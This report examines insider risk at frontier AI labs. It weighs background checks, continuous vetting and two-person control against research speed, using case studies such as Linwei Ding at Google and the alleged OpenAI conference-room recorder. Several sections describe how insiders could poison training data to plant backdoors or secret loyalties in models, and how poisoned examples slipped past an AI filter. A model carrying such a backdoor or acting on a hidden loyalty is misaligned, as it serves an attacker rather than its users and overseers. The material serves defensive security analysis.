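# Background checks and two-person control against insider risk at AI labs, and their cost in research speed

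## What an AI lab must protect from its own staff

Insider risk is the risk that someone an organisation trusts with access will use that access to harm it, on purpose or not. Intelligence services, nuclear sites and high-security biology laboratories have long used two controls against it. Background checks examine a person's identity, record, finances and ties before they get access, and continuous vetting continues these checks during employment. Two-person integrity requires two authorised people for any critical operation, each able to recognise and stop a wrong act by the other. Security researchers now propose both controls for companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

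How much of the insider risk at an AI lab would background checks and two-person control remove? How much would they harm the lab's work and staff, especially by slowing research, but also by reducing access to foreign talent, privacy and employees' freedom to dissent?

### Who counts as an insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, a guidance page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes contractors, vendors, repair staff and former employees. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on personnel security, uses the word more narrowly, for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The broad definition is more useful for choosing controls, because a control has to apply to everyone with access before anyone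 has done anything wrong.

Some insiders steal copies of something valuable, for money, for a foreign government or in the hope of a better job. Others damage or corrupt something in place, often out of grievance. CISA mentions people who want to "get even" over a missed promotion or a dismissal. An employee who has been bribed, threatened or swayed by an appeal to loyalty may do either on behalf of somebody else, such as an intelligence service or a criminal group. Careless employees mean no harm. Some are negligent, knowing the rules but ignoring them, while others make honest mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong address. *Malicious Insider Threats*, a short research overview, suggests training and better procedures against honest mistakes, and more engaged workers against negligence.

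One person can fit several of these descriptions. A recruited insider may commit theft or sabotage at an outsider's direction, so Martin and Mercer treat intention and outside influence as separate scales. They think insiders could do the most harm when a capable outside actor, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs them. They also report that most known insiders turned against their organization after joining, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. A check before hiring therefore cannot find harmful intentions in most of them, because they have not yet formed any.

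### Three assets, and how each can be lost

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality, which means keeping information secret, from integrity, which means keeping data and systems authentic and free of unauthorised changes. They usually add availability, which means keeping systems running. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that companies already have a market incentive to prevent outages, because outages cost them revenue. A frontier lab has two main secrets to keep, its model weights and its algorithmic insights. It also has to protect the integrity of the data, code and training runs that produce its models.

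Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and they hold nearly everything the lab paid for. A RAND study of how to secure them (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since superseded. Somebody who steals the weights avoids that expense, but needs chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure fixed before training, which the weights may reveal. Thiergart (2025) warned in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, that a thief can also strip out the safety training. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, about 40 people from across the industry who want to make the highest grade of security available to American labs.

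The weights of a frontier model are easier to protect because they run to terabytes, too much to memorise or dictate. The file has to pass through a network, a storage device or a machine with access to it, and at any of those points a system can measure, slow or refuse the transfer, or hold it until a second person approves. RAND adds that most work with weights does not require reading the whole file, so a lab can let staff use a model through an interface that resists copying. These controls depend on there being no copies outside the lab's secured servers, but in May 2025 Thiergart said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights.

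Algorithmic insights are harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines them as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, before Google published it, and the method of tuning a trained model on human ratings of its answers. Between 2012 and 2023, improvements of this kind halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief who steals weights gets one model, ready to run, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterward, provided the thief or a buyer has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

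A complete training pipeline can fill tens of thousands of lines of code, and a thief would have to copy files to steal it, as with model weights. Other insights fit into a sentence or Thiergart's "couple lines of code", so a researcher can simply remember them, and no security scan can detect that. Small insights can still be important. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

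A lab can decide whom it tells and how much it tells each person, but it cannot take knowledge back. The words "or had" in the official definition matter for this reason. Closing a former employee's account ends their access to the weights but does not erase what they remember. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore add former employees and elicitation, which means drawing secrets out of someone in apparently ordinary conversation, to the attack methods in RAND's earlier study. The 20 specialists they consulted worried most about such human channels. This is expert judgement rather than a count of incidents, but it makes sense for an asset that people carry in their memory. General guidance for employers also gives departures more attention than before. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the agency's revision of 9 September 2026 added material on employees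 who leave on bad terms.

An attack on integrity changes a model without stealing anything. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish model sabotage, which makes a model less capable or less efficient, from model subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker. A subverted model might have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour such as writing insecure code whenever a trigger phrase appears. In the long run, they worry most about a secret loyalty, where the model pursues the attacker's interests across many situations without a trigger.

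An insider would most likely tamper with a model through its training data. An outsider can post poisoned text on public websites, but the lab's filters may remove it. An insider can read the filtering code and write examples that pass it. The later stages of training also use mostly private data, which generally takes inside access to tamper with. Very little poisoned data may be enough. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents planted a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Frontier models are much larger, so the result is a reason for concern but doesn't measure the risk to a frontier lab. They also cite an experiment in which a language model used as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples, even with a full description of the attack.

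Cruder tampering is easier to catch. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and record each copy's error rate, so random changes to the weights show up as a sudden jump in error rate. A bug that quietly wastes computing time is harder to notice, and Thiergart warned of covert sabotage that takes effect gradually at first. In a laboratory where experiments fail every week for innocent reasons, people could easily blame the losses on bad luck.

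Export alarms don't detect an insider who plants a backdoor in a model, because no file leaves the building, and the backdoored model may pass its tests. The best time to stop the attack is before the change takes effect, when a second person can still review the new data or code. The reviewer has to understand it well enough to see what is wrong. Approval from a colleague who doesn't understand the change might catch an honest mistake but won't stop an attack.

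### The five security levels

Discussions of lab security rely on the scale in RAND's 2024 study, which grades a system by the most capable attacker it could be expected to stop. RAND assigns each class of attacker a rough budget of people, time and money, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use these budgets in their own study.

- SL1 would probably stop amateurs, on the scale of one person with limited skills, several days and $1,000.
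- SL2 would probably stop most professional hackers looking for an easy target, on the scale of one capable person with several weeks and $10,000.
- SL3 would probably stop crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees, on the scale of ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, or of a single insider with far less money and far better access.
- SL4 would probably stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations, on the scale of 100 specialists with a year and $10 million.
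- SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, on the scale of 1,000 specialists with several years and $1 billion.

RAND's scale covers insiders only from SL3 up, though RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at SL2. It groups them with crime syndicates because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures overlap only partly. An employee who works for a major state belongs at SL4 or SL5, because the state backs that employee with money, patience and technical help.

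The scale also does not cover integrity, or protection against tampering. Both RAND studies concern the loss of secrets, and Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent framework for integrity. Access controls and monitoring help against both dangers, but a lab could meet the benchmark for a high level and still have nobody checking what goes into its training data.

### Compartmentalisation and research velocity

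Compartmentalisation gives each person access only to what their work requires. This limits what any one insider can take, even one who has passed every background check. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make it the central principle for protecting insights, in a scheme that ranges from informal need-to-know habits to top compartments that share no staff. Labs already practise some of it. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos* reports that a former OpenAI engineer described the company's information as divided among Slack workspaces with layered permissions. The essay *How useful is the information you get*, on what people learn by working inside AI companies, also describes some compartmentalisation there.

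Restricting staff access can reduce research velocity, which is how fast a lab turns ideas into experiments and results. Industrial AI research grew out of universities and kept their habit of sharing work openly. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* recalls Mark Zuckerberg attending an academic conference to launch Facebook's AI research unit. Google published the transformer for anyone to use, which led to OpenAI's GPT models, among other results, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. Labs have since become far more secretive towards outsiders, but open access within a lab still has clear benefits. A researcher who can read colleagues' code, data and failed runs can avoid repeating their mistakes, quickly borrow their techniques, and may notice errors or sabotage in work she was not asked to review. Brass-Gershovich and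 colleagues similarly note that AI researchers often need to combine insights from several domains, which the sealed compartments in their own strictest level prevent.

The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months on the trend up to 2023. At that rate, a lab that fell two months behind in its methods would need about 19 per cent more computing power to reach the same performance. This figure is calculated from a historical average and is not a forecast for any particular lab, but it explains why research managers resist delays that a bank or a ministry would hardly notice.

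Among the experts RAND interviewed for the 2024 study, the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those likely to do great harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. Two years later, the disagreement had narrowed. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly accepted that strong measures were necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense in a given organisation. Thiergart, who wants labs to be able to reach SL5, thinks that compartmentalisation as extreme as that of secret government programmes would carry "prohibitive productivity costs". She would rather adapt the government's methods where they fit an AI lab and invent new ones otherwise.

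## Insider cases at AI companies, tested against the two controls

Whether background checks and two-person control are worth slowing research for depends partly on what insiders at AI companies have done, and on whether either control would have stopped them. Few cases are public. The most fully documented involves a Google engineer who copied confidential files for almost a year. Google discovered the copying nearly eight months after he stopped.

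### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software that runs Google's data centres for training AI models, and he was authorised to access confidential information about their chips, machines and management systems. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) is the prosecutors' most detailed account of what he did with that access.

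On 21 May 2022, three years after he joined Google, Ding began copying text from the company's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop. He turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account, continuing until 2 May 2023. Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network, but prosecutors say his method helped him avoid immediate detection. They first counted over 500 files (Department of Justice, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, March 2024) and later more than 1,000. At trial they called 105 of the documents trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The secrets concerned Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, but did not include model weights.

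About three weeks after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer, at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. Ding spent the five months from late October 2022 in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he was running his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for training large models. He told Google about neither company, although his contract forbade outside work in Google's line of business.

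On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded more files, this time from China, and Google noticed. He told an investigator that he only wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He kept his network access for another three weeks, during which he booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned. On 29 December, Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing the month before. It cut off his access, searched his network history and found the uploads going back to May 2022. Investigators also reviewed footage from his building's entrance, which showed another employee scanning his badge on three days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

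A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described this as the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The judge let the theft counts stand and on 1 September sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts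 US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

His lawyers argued that Google had hardly treated the documents as secrets, because over 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them. Prosecutors replied, in effect, that Google restricted the trade secrets to people whose work related to them. Both claims could be true, since the lawyers were describing many of the documents and the prosecutors were describing the most sensitive ones. The jury had to decide only whether Google took reasonable measures to keep its secrets, which is a much lower standard than RAND's upper security levels.

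A background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing. Prosecutors described no wrongdoing before May 2022, so Ding's case fits Martin and Mercer's observation that most known insiders turn against their employer after joining.

More evidence would have been available to continuous vetting, which adds reporting duties. Google already told staff to report remote work from abroad, but a reporting duty works only if the employee is honest or somebody checks. An investigator who searched company registers and investor events could have found Zhisuan during 2023, but by then Ding had been uploading files for more than half a year. The best early warning was his long stay in China, midway through the uploads.

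A second approver would not have stopped Ding. Under multi-party authorisation, software refuses a request until a second authorised person approves it, but Ding made no request. He already had permission to read the documents, and he copied them by hand into an ordinary application. Google could have required approval for uploads to personal accounts, but an automatic block would have worked as well without taking up a colleague's time. The borrowed badge also suggests a weakness in any rule that depends on a colleague, since the person who scanned it, a former intern according to Bloomberg Government, did so because Ding asked.

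### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors allege that around 28 September he hid a recorder behind the television in a restricted conference room that executives used. ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, a Chinese article based on the Wall Street Journal's report, describes the device as a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, wrapped in toilet paper. Staff found it two days later and OpenAI called in the FBI, according to Dnews' *Υπάλληλος της ΑΙ κατηγορείται ότι «φύτεψε» συσκευή καταγραφής σε αίθουσα συνεδριάσεων*, which draws on the BBC's coverage.

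Prosecutors also describe the preceding weeks in the criminal complaint, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an Israeli report on the court papers. They say that between 17 August and 16 September Alfozan asked a workplace AI tool where OpenAI staff usually met outside partners, and which meetings a particular room would host that day. They also found questions in a chatbot account linked to his partner about how to build a recorder and access it remotely. Security footage placed him near the conference room eight times in September, although he had no permission to attend the meetings there. After the discovery, OpenAI installed a camera, which recorded him looking behind the television on 5 October. That day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found a similar recorder, his wallet and his identity card.

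Nobody has publicly established who the recordings were for. Reuters reported in November (via NDTV) that Alfozan had searched for internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who tried to recruit him for an AI venture. Prosecutors say the Saudi government first paid for one-way tickets home for his wife and baby son, and that a Saudi military official rebooked them after a cancellation. The defence says the official is her brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem.

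Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one count of illegally intercepting communications, which carries up to five years in prison. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint. OpenAI says it has no indication that anyone compromised or stole its model weights, source code or customer data.

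Even if the allegations are true, a check at hiring might have found nothing. Alfozan had studied in the United States and had held permanent residence since 2020. Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, so neither man was a "foreign person" under US export law at the time of the conduct. A check into foreign ties could have found only the contact with the Saudi royal, and the reports do not date it. Continuous vetting might have revealed it later if OpenAI required staff to report foreign contacts and job offers and Alfozan complied.

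His questions to the workplace AI tool were an earlier and more specific warning, and OpenAI could have seen them in its own records. Reading them would count as monitoring, since vetting examines an employee's finances, record and ties rather than activity on company systems. Multi-party authorisation would not have helped, because hiding a microphone requires no approval from a computer system. A rule that nobody may be in the room alone could have stopped him, but it would have meant applying vault-level security to a conference room.

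### How much an OpenAI employee could read

In the same Reuters article, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that the company kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access to the code therefore needed no hidden device to see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting service GitHub and the messaging app Slack.

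OpenAI disputes part of this account. It says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository leaves out the model weights and some of its code. The company and one of the five people also say that OpenAI has since restricted access to sensitive research. The dispute is therefore mostly about algorithmic insights.

Until recently, the repository was so large and complicated that an intruder could easily get lost in it, which gave some protection. An AI agent can now search that much material quickly, and an assistant with access to everything an employee may read saves a disloyal employee weeks of searching. Alfozan's alleged use of an internal AI tool to look up rooms, meetings and travel plans is a small example of this problem.

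Wide internal access also helps outsiders, because anyone who takes over an employee's account can read whatever that employee can. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and through them reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. They reported their findings to OpenAI, which thanked them. In 2023, a hacker took details about GPT-4 from Slack channels that, according to OpenAI, were open to the whole company. That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

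For both controls, the number of people with access matters as much as the quality of each check. If a thousand people can read a secret, a lab has to be right about all of them. Compartmentalisation reduces that number, and it would have been a more direct limit on what Ding could copy than vetting or a second approver.

### North Korean workers under false identities

Ding and Alfozan worked under their own names, but North Korea has placed many remote workers in American companies under other people's names, mostly to earn wages for its government. In June 2025 the Justice Department described schemes that placed workers at more than 100 companies. Accomplices in the United States received the company laptops and kept them online so the workers appeared to be in the country. In July 2025 a court sentenced one such accomplice, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison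 for her part in a scheme that involved 309 American companies.

Prosecutors alleged that a worker in one of the schemes took export-controlled technical data from a Californian defence contractor that develops equipment using AI. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used its Claude models to pass technical interviews and then do the work, so they no longer needed to be good programmers or fluent in English.

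KnowBe4, a security training company, published an account of hiring one of these workers in July 2024 as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The applicant attended four video interviews and looked like the AI-altered photograph on his application. The background check found no problems because he had used the stolen identity of a real American. KnowBe4 discovered him when the laptop it had sent him began loading malware. The company said it lost no data.

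Impostor hires are the only kind of case in which a check at hiring is clearly the right control, but the usual check failed. A search of criminal and employment records covers the person named on the application, but doesn't establish that the applicant is that person. Meeting new staff in person and inspecting their original documents would stop most of these schemes. Repeating the record checks would not help, because they would still cover the innocent American whose identity the impostor used. Two-person control could limit the damage after a mistaken hire, because an impostor with valid credentials would still need a colleague's approval to export weights or change a training run.

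### A departing engineer at xAI

Rival labs often recruit from each other, and an employee who changes jobs may take files along. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. It alleged that he had copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal device, then renamed files and deleted logs to hide it. He had also sold about $7 million of xAI stock. According to xAI, he admitted to taking files in a meeting that month, and the company later found other material on his devices that he had not mentioned. These are claims in a civil suit, and xAI has an interest in making the loss sound large. Mint reports that OpenAI and Apple have been in court over similar claims about recruited employees.

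Neither background checks nor two-person control works well against this kind of loss. An early engineer at a start-up has no suspicious past to find, and looking for a better job is legal and normally private. A large sale of stock might prompt a review, but many honest employees sell stock too. A lab could require a second person to approve transfers to personal devices, or block them entirely, but the engineer could still leave with whatever they remember.

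### Sabotage of model training at ByteDance

In all these cases, someone allegedly tried to take something or to draw a salary under a false name. One company, ByteDance, has publicly accused an insider of damaging model training. In October 2024, the Chinese company, which created TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. It said its commercial products were unaffected and that reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

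If ByteDance's account is accurate, this case is the best argument for two-person control among the cases described here. A student intern has little history for a background check to examine. If a second person had been required to review changes to shared training code before they took effect, that reviewer might have stopped the attack, provided they could recognise harmful code and the intern could not bypass the review.

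### The three questions, case by case

The answers below assume that a lab applies each control competently, and that the unproven allegations are true.

| Case and status | Would a check at hiring have found anything? | Would continuous vetting? | Would a second approver have stood in the way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google: convicted of trade-secret theft, with appeals pending | Probably not; the copying began three years after he joined | Probably, through his outside jobs and his stay in China, but after many files had gone | No; he could already read the files and needed no approval to copy them |
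| Alfozan, OpenAI: charged, pleaded not guilty | Nothing in the public record suggests it | Possibly, through the alleged Saudi contact | No, unless nobody could enter the room alone |
| North Korean remote workers: some convictions of accomplices | Yes, if the employer verifies identity in person; a records search alone failed at KnowBe4 | Unlikely, because the record checks follow the stolen identity | Not at hiring, but it could limit the damage afterwards |
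| Former xAI engineer: civil suit | Probably not | Unlikely, except perhaps through the stock sale | Only if transfers to personal devices needed approval |
| ByteDance intern: employer's accusation and lawsuit | Probably not | Unlikely | Probably, if a competent reviewer had to approve code changes |

Neither background checks nor two-person control led to the discoveries at Google, OpenAI or KnowBe4. Google reacted to an upload from China and then to news of a public presentation. It had recorded enough to catch Ding long before, but searched his history only when it had another reason to distrust him. OpenAI's staff found an object behind a television, and KnowBe4's security software raised an alarm.

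### Executives as targets

Most discussion of insider risk concerns engineers, but a senior executive usually knows more about a company's plans, and fewer people are willing to question an executive's odd requests.

Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, estimated in The Straits Times' *Help wanted* that 90 per cent of the companies he knows ignore the risk of a spy compromising an executive. He based the figure on his own impression. A recruiter of security chiefs added in the same article that "security teams don't have a veto" over what executives do. Vetting is therefore hardest to enforce at the top, where the people under review can overrule the reviewers. Two-person control has an advantage here if the software applies it to everyone regardless of rank, because a compromised or blackmailed executive then cannot export a model alone.

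### What the public record leaves out

No insider is confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights. According to the International AI Safety Report, written by a large international group of experts, there had been no confirmed theft of such weights by anyone as of December 2025, and the cases that became public in 2026 include none either. Less valuable weights have leaked. In 2023 somebody put Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had shared it with approved researchers, and in January 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. CISA's broad definition of an insider would include that employee, although a lab's own background checks would not cover a customer's staff.

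There is also no confirmed case of an insider planting a backdoor or a secret loyalty in a frontier model. The lack of confirmed cases is mildly reassuring about theft, since a stolen model might eventually turn up in somebody's product. It is much less reassuring about subversion, because a model with a successful backdoor looks ordinary until someone uses the backdoor.

The known cases are also a biased sample, because they include only people who were caught. Ding came within days of leaving the country with the stolen files. A more careful insider would not have founded a company on the stolen material and advertised it to investors, and a competent intelligence service would help its insider avoid such mistakes. Randy Watt, who runs a firm that assesses companies' security, told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He has a commercial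 interest in that estimate, and nobody has the data to check it.

Companies also decide which incidents the public hears about. In April 2023, OpenAI told its staff about that year's intrusion into its Slack channels, but the public learned of it only when the New York Times reported it more than a year later. A firm that quietly dismisses an employee avoids embarrassment, a long trial and the risk of revealing in court what it wanted to protect. The cases that reach court mostly involve copied files or physical devices, which leave evidence, while a researcher who describes a training method to a new employer leaves almost none.

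Another bias makes the two controls look worse than they are, because everyone in the table got past whatever checks their employer had. The table omits any applicant a lab rejected after finding a false identity, and any engineer who gave up a plan because a colleague would have had to approve it, so it cannot show how many attempts the controls prevented.

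## Background checks and continuous vetting

There are too few public cases at AI companies to show how well screening works. Most of the evidence on background checks and continuous vetting comes from the US government, which has investigated the backgrounds of millions of people since the Second World War. Its researchers have studied those who later turned out to be spies. This evidence concerns people who betrayed state secrets, so it applies only partly to AI labs. Martin and Mercer also warn that many established practices in personnel security have little empirical evidence behind them.

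### The layers of screening

Employers need to verify identity first, because every later check searches for records under a name, and the name given to KnowBe4 was stolen. Fingerprints are stronger proof than documents because they link a person to any earlier arrest, whatever name they now use. The most basic federal investigation includes a search of the FBI's name and fingerprint records, according to *Personnel Security*, a chapter in the 1997 report of US Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's commission on government secrecy. Most private employers can search the FBI's fingerprint files only if a law authorises it for their industry.

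The next layer is the ordinary commercial check that a technology company buys for a new employee. It typically covers only criminal records and past employment, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda by specialists from RAND and several security firms. It can expose a fraud conviction or an invented job, but it misses debts, foreign contacts and misconduct that never reached a court. Former employers often confirm only dates and a job title, and a researcher who finished a doctorate last year has little work history to check. If she lived abroad, the employer depends on whatever records foreign courts and universities will release.

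A more careful employer also checks finances. With the applicant's consent, it can buy a credit report, which lists loans, missed payments and bankruptcies. The report doesn't show savings, shares or foreign bank accounts, so it is better at finding people who need money than people who have suddenly received some. In the 1990s, the US government tried to fill this gap with a financial disclosure form for staff with access to its most sensitive secrets. *Personnel Security* reports that nearly all members of the interagency committee on personnel security thought the form would add little, and that neither the CIA nor the Customs Service had measured whether the forms they already used did any good. An AI lab could ask its most trusted staff for the same disclosure, but it would have no bank or tax records to check their answers against.

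Questions about foreign relatives, contacts and travel have a somewhat better statistical basis. *Espionage by the Numbers*, Fischer's analysis for the Defense Security Service, covers 148 American espionage cases from 1945 to 1998. Of the offenders, 39 per cent had foreign relatives, a substantially higher share than among cleared staff. Among the 30 whom a foreign intelligence service had recruited, 21 had foreign relatives, compared with 29 of the 88 volunteers. But in most cases the relative played no part in the recruitment, and most of the relatives lived in or came from friendly countries. A foreign tie is therefore a weak sign in any one person, and would be weaker still at an AI lab where many researchers grew up abroad. Screening by nationality also raises legal and practical problems. A lab can ask about foreign contacts and search public company registers, but only a government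 can compare the names with its intelligence files.

The most thorough background check is for a Top Secret clearance. The applicant fills in a long personal history. Investigators then interview the applicant, former spouses, employers, neighbours and referees. They also search police records and obtain credit, military and medical records. Some agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, add a psychological evaluation and a polygraph test, which records pulse, breathing and sweating during questioning to try to detect lies.

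*Personnel Security* cites a 1996 study of cases in which investigators had uncovered something incriminating. In 81 per cent of them, the applicant had supplied it on the form or in the interview. Former spouses and employers were also good sources, while neighbours were the most expensive people to interview and among the least useful. This reliance on applicants is a problem for any company that wants to copy the method, because people seeking a clearance have stronger reasons to be candid. Lying on the clearance form is a federal crime, while someone who lies to an AI lab usually risks only the job. Clearance investigators can also check files that no employer can see.

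A lab cannot order a clearance investigation itself. A federal agency has to sponsor the clearance, and the person must need access to classified information, which a company's model weights normally are not. Gekker and colleagues describe two possible solutions. The government could extend its clearance system to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or it could run parts of the investigation for labs, such as a check for ties to foreign intelligence services, without granting a clearance.

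All these inquiries describe a person only up to a certain date. For decades the government updated them by reinvestigating people with Top Secret clearances every five years. *Personnel Security* proposed having computers scan criminal, credit, travel and business records between reinvestigations, with the employee's advance permission. The government now does this for most of its cleared workforce, so it can learn of a new arrest or bankruptcy soon after it happens. Cleared staff must also report foreign travel, close foreign contacts and some changes in their finances.

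*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes how Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor in Hawaii with a Top Secret clearance, evaded one of these duties. In 2011 he met a Chinese graduate student, began an affair with her and gave her classified information. The rules required him to disclose the relationship, but he listed her on the form under a man's name.

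An AI lab could copy much of continuous vetting. It could buy alerts about new court records, require staff to declare outside jobs, and search company registers. But it could not see border crossings, tax returns or intelligence reports without government help, and most of the information that might identify a recruited spy is in those records.

### The adjudicative guidelines

Investigators collect the facts about an applicant, and an official called an adjudicator decides whether to grant the clearance. The adjudicator follows Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), in force since June 2017. It lists thirteen areas of concern: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities, and use of information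 technology.

The directive explains why each area matters, then lists conditions that could disqualify an applicant and others that could excuse the problem. Unpaid debts, for example, can disqualify an applicant, but they count for less if they came from a divorce, an illness or a lost job and the applicant has dealt with them responsibly. The adjudicator then has to judge the whole person, considering how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the applicant was at the time, and whether it leaves them open to blackmail. The adjudicator must refuse the clearance if doubt remains.

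PERSEREC's *Adjudicative Desk Reference*, a handbook from the Pentagon's research centre on personnel security, describes the aim as "reasonable assurance" about a person's history. This is a judgement of general reliability, and few people fail it. A 1993 study cited in *Personnel Security* found that more than 96 per cent of the Defense Department's decisions were favourable, though some unsuitable people presumably never apply.

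An AI lab would have to adapt these rules. It has no reason to demand allegiance to the United States from a Canadian or French researcher, and employment law limits what it may ask about health. The guidelines on outside activities, protected information and information technology, which cover conduct like Ding's secret jobs and his uploads to a personal account, would apply almost unchanged. The written list of mitigating circumstances may be the part most worth copying, because it gives staff a reason to admit a problem and discourages managers from acting on vague suspicion.

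### The Human Reliability Program

The US Department of Energy goes further for people who handle nuclear weapons or the material used to make them. To enter its Human Reliability Program, they must already hold the department's highest clearance. Before certification and every year after, each person goes through a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a new security review. The medical assessment includes an interview with a psychologist, and a written psychological test at the start and every third year. Participants also take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year.

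Between reviews, participants must report behaviour that raises doubts about a colleague's reliability or their own. A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone has become unreliable must take that person off the sensitive work at once. Officials then decide whether to restore or withdraw the certification.

A clearance investigation assesses whether a person's history justifies trust. The annual review also assesses whether the person is currently fit for the job. A loyal employee may be unfit for a few months because of a bereavement or a new medicine. Since removal can be temporary and need not imply wrongdoing, a supervisor should find it easier to act early, and the employee has less to fear from asking for help. *Personnel Security* recommended similar yearly reviews for the most sensitive posts elsewhere in government, as a cheaper way to watch for change than repeated field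 investigations.

The programme would be hard to justify for a lab's whole staff but would make more sense for the few people who can export weights or alter a major training run. Its medical parts would meet the strongest legal and personal objections, but a lab could adopt the supervisor's review and temporary removal from sensitive work without them. Those measures would work only if supervisors knew their staff well, which is doubtful where a manager deals with a researcher mainly through chat messages and a weekly call.

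### Do the signs appear, and does anyone act?

The argument for repeated screening has three premises: insiders show signs that other people can detect, the signs often appear after hiring, and someone acts on them. PERSEREC's studies of convicted American spies, published since 1992, make it possible to test all three.

Some evidence suggests that insiders show warning signs. More than 42 per cent of the offenders in Fischer's data had abused drugs or alcohol. Of the 150 American spies known by 2001, 41 had gone through a divorce, a death in the family, a new relationship or a similar upheaval shortly before they first tried to spy. But the researchers worked mostly from press reports and court records, and reporters look hard for flaws in a spy's life after an arrest. Nobody examined loyal colleagues as closely, many of whom also drink too much or get divorced. The signs may also be most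 common among the least competent spies. Fischer found that offenders caught before passing any secrets were more likely to abuse drugs or alcohol than those who succeeded.

Financial motives can be easier to trace than most others, but they have become less common. Herbig grouped 209 Americans by when they began espionage or a related offence. Money was a motive for 41 per cent of those who began between 1947 and 1979, 45 per cent in the 1980s and 28 per cent from 1990 on. In the last group, 68 per cent received no payment, so a search for unexplained wealth would not have exposed them.

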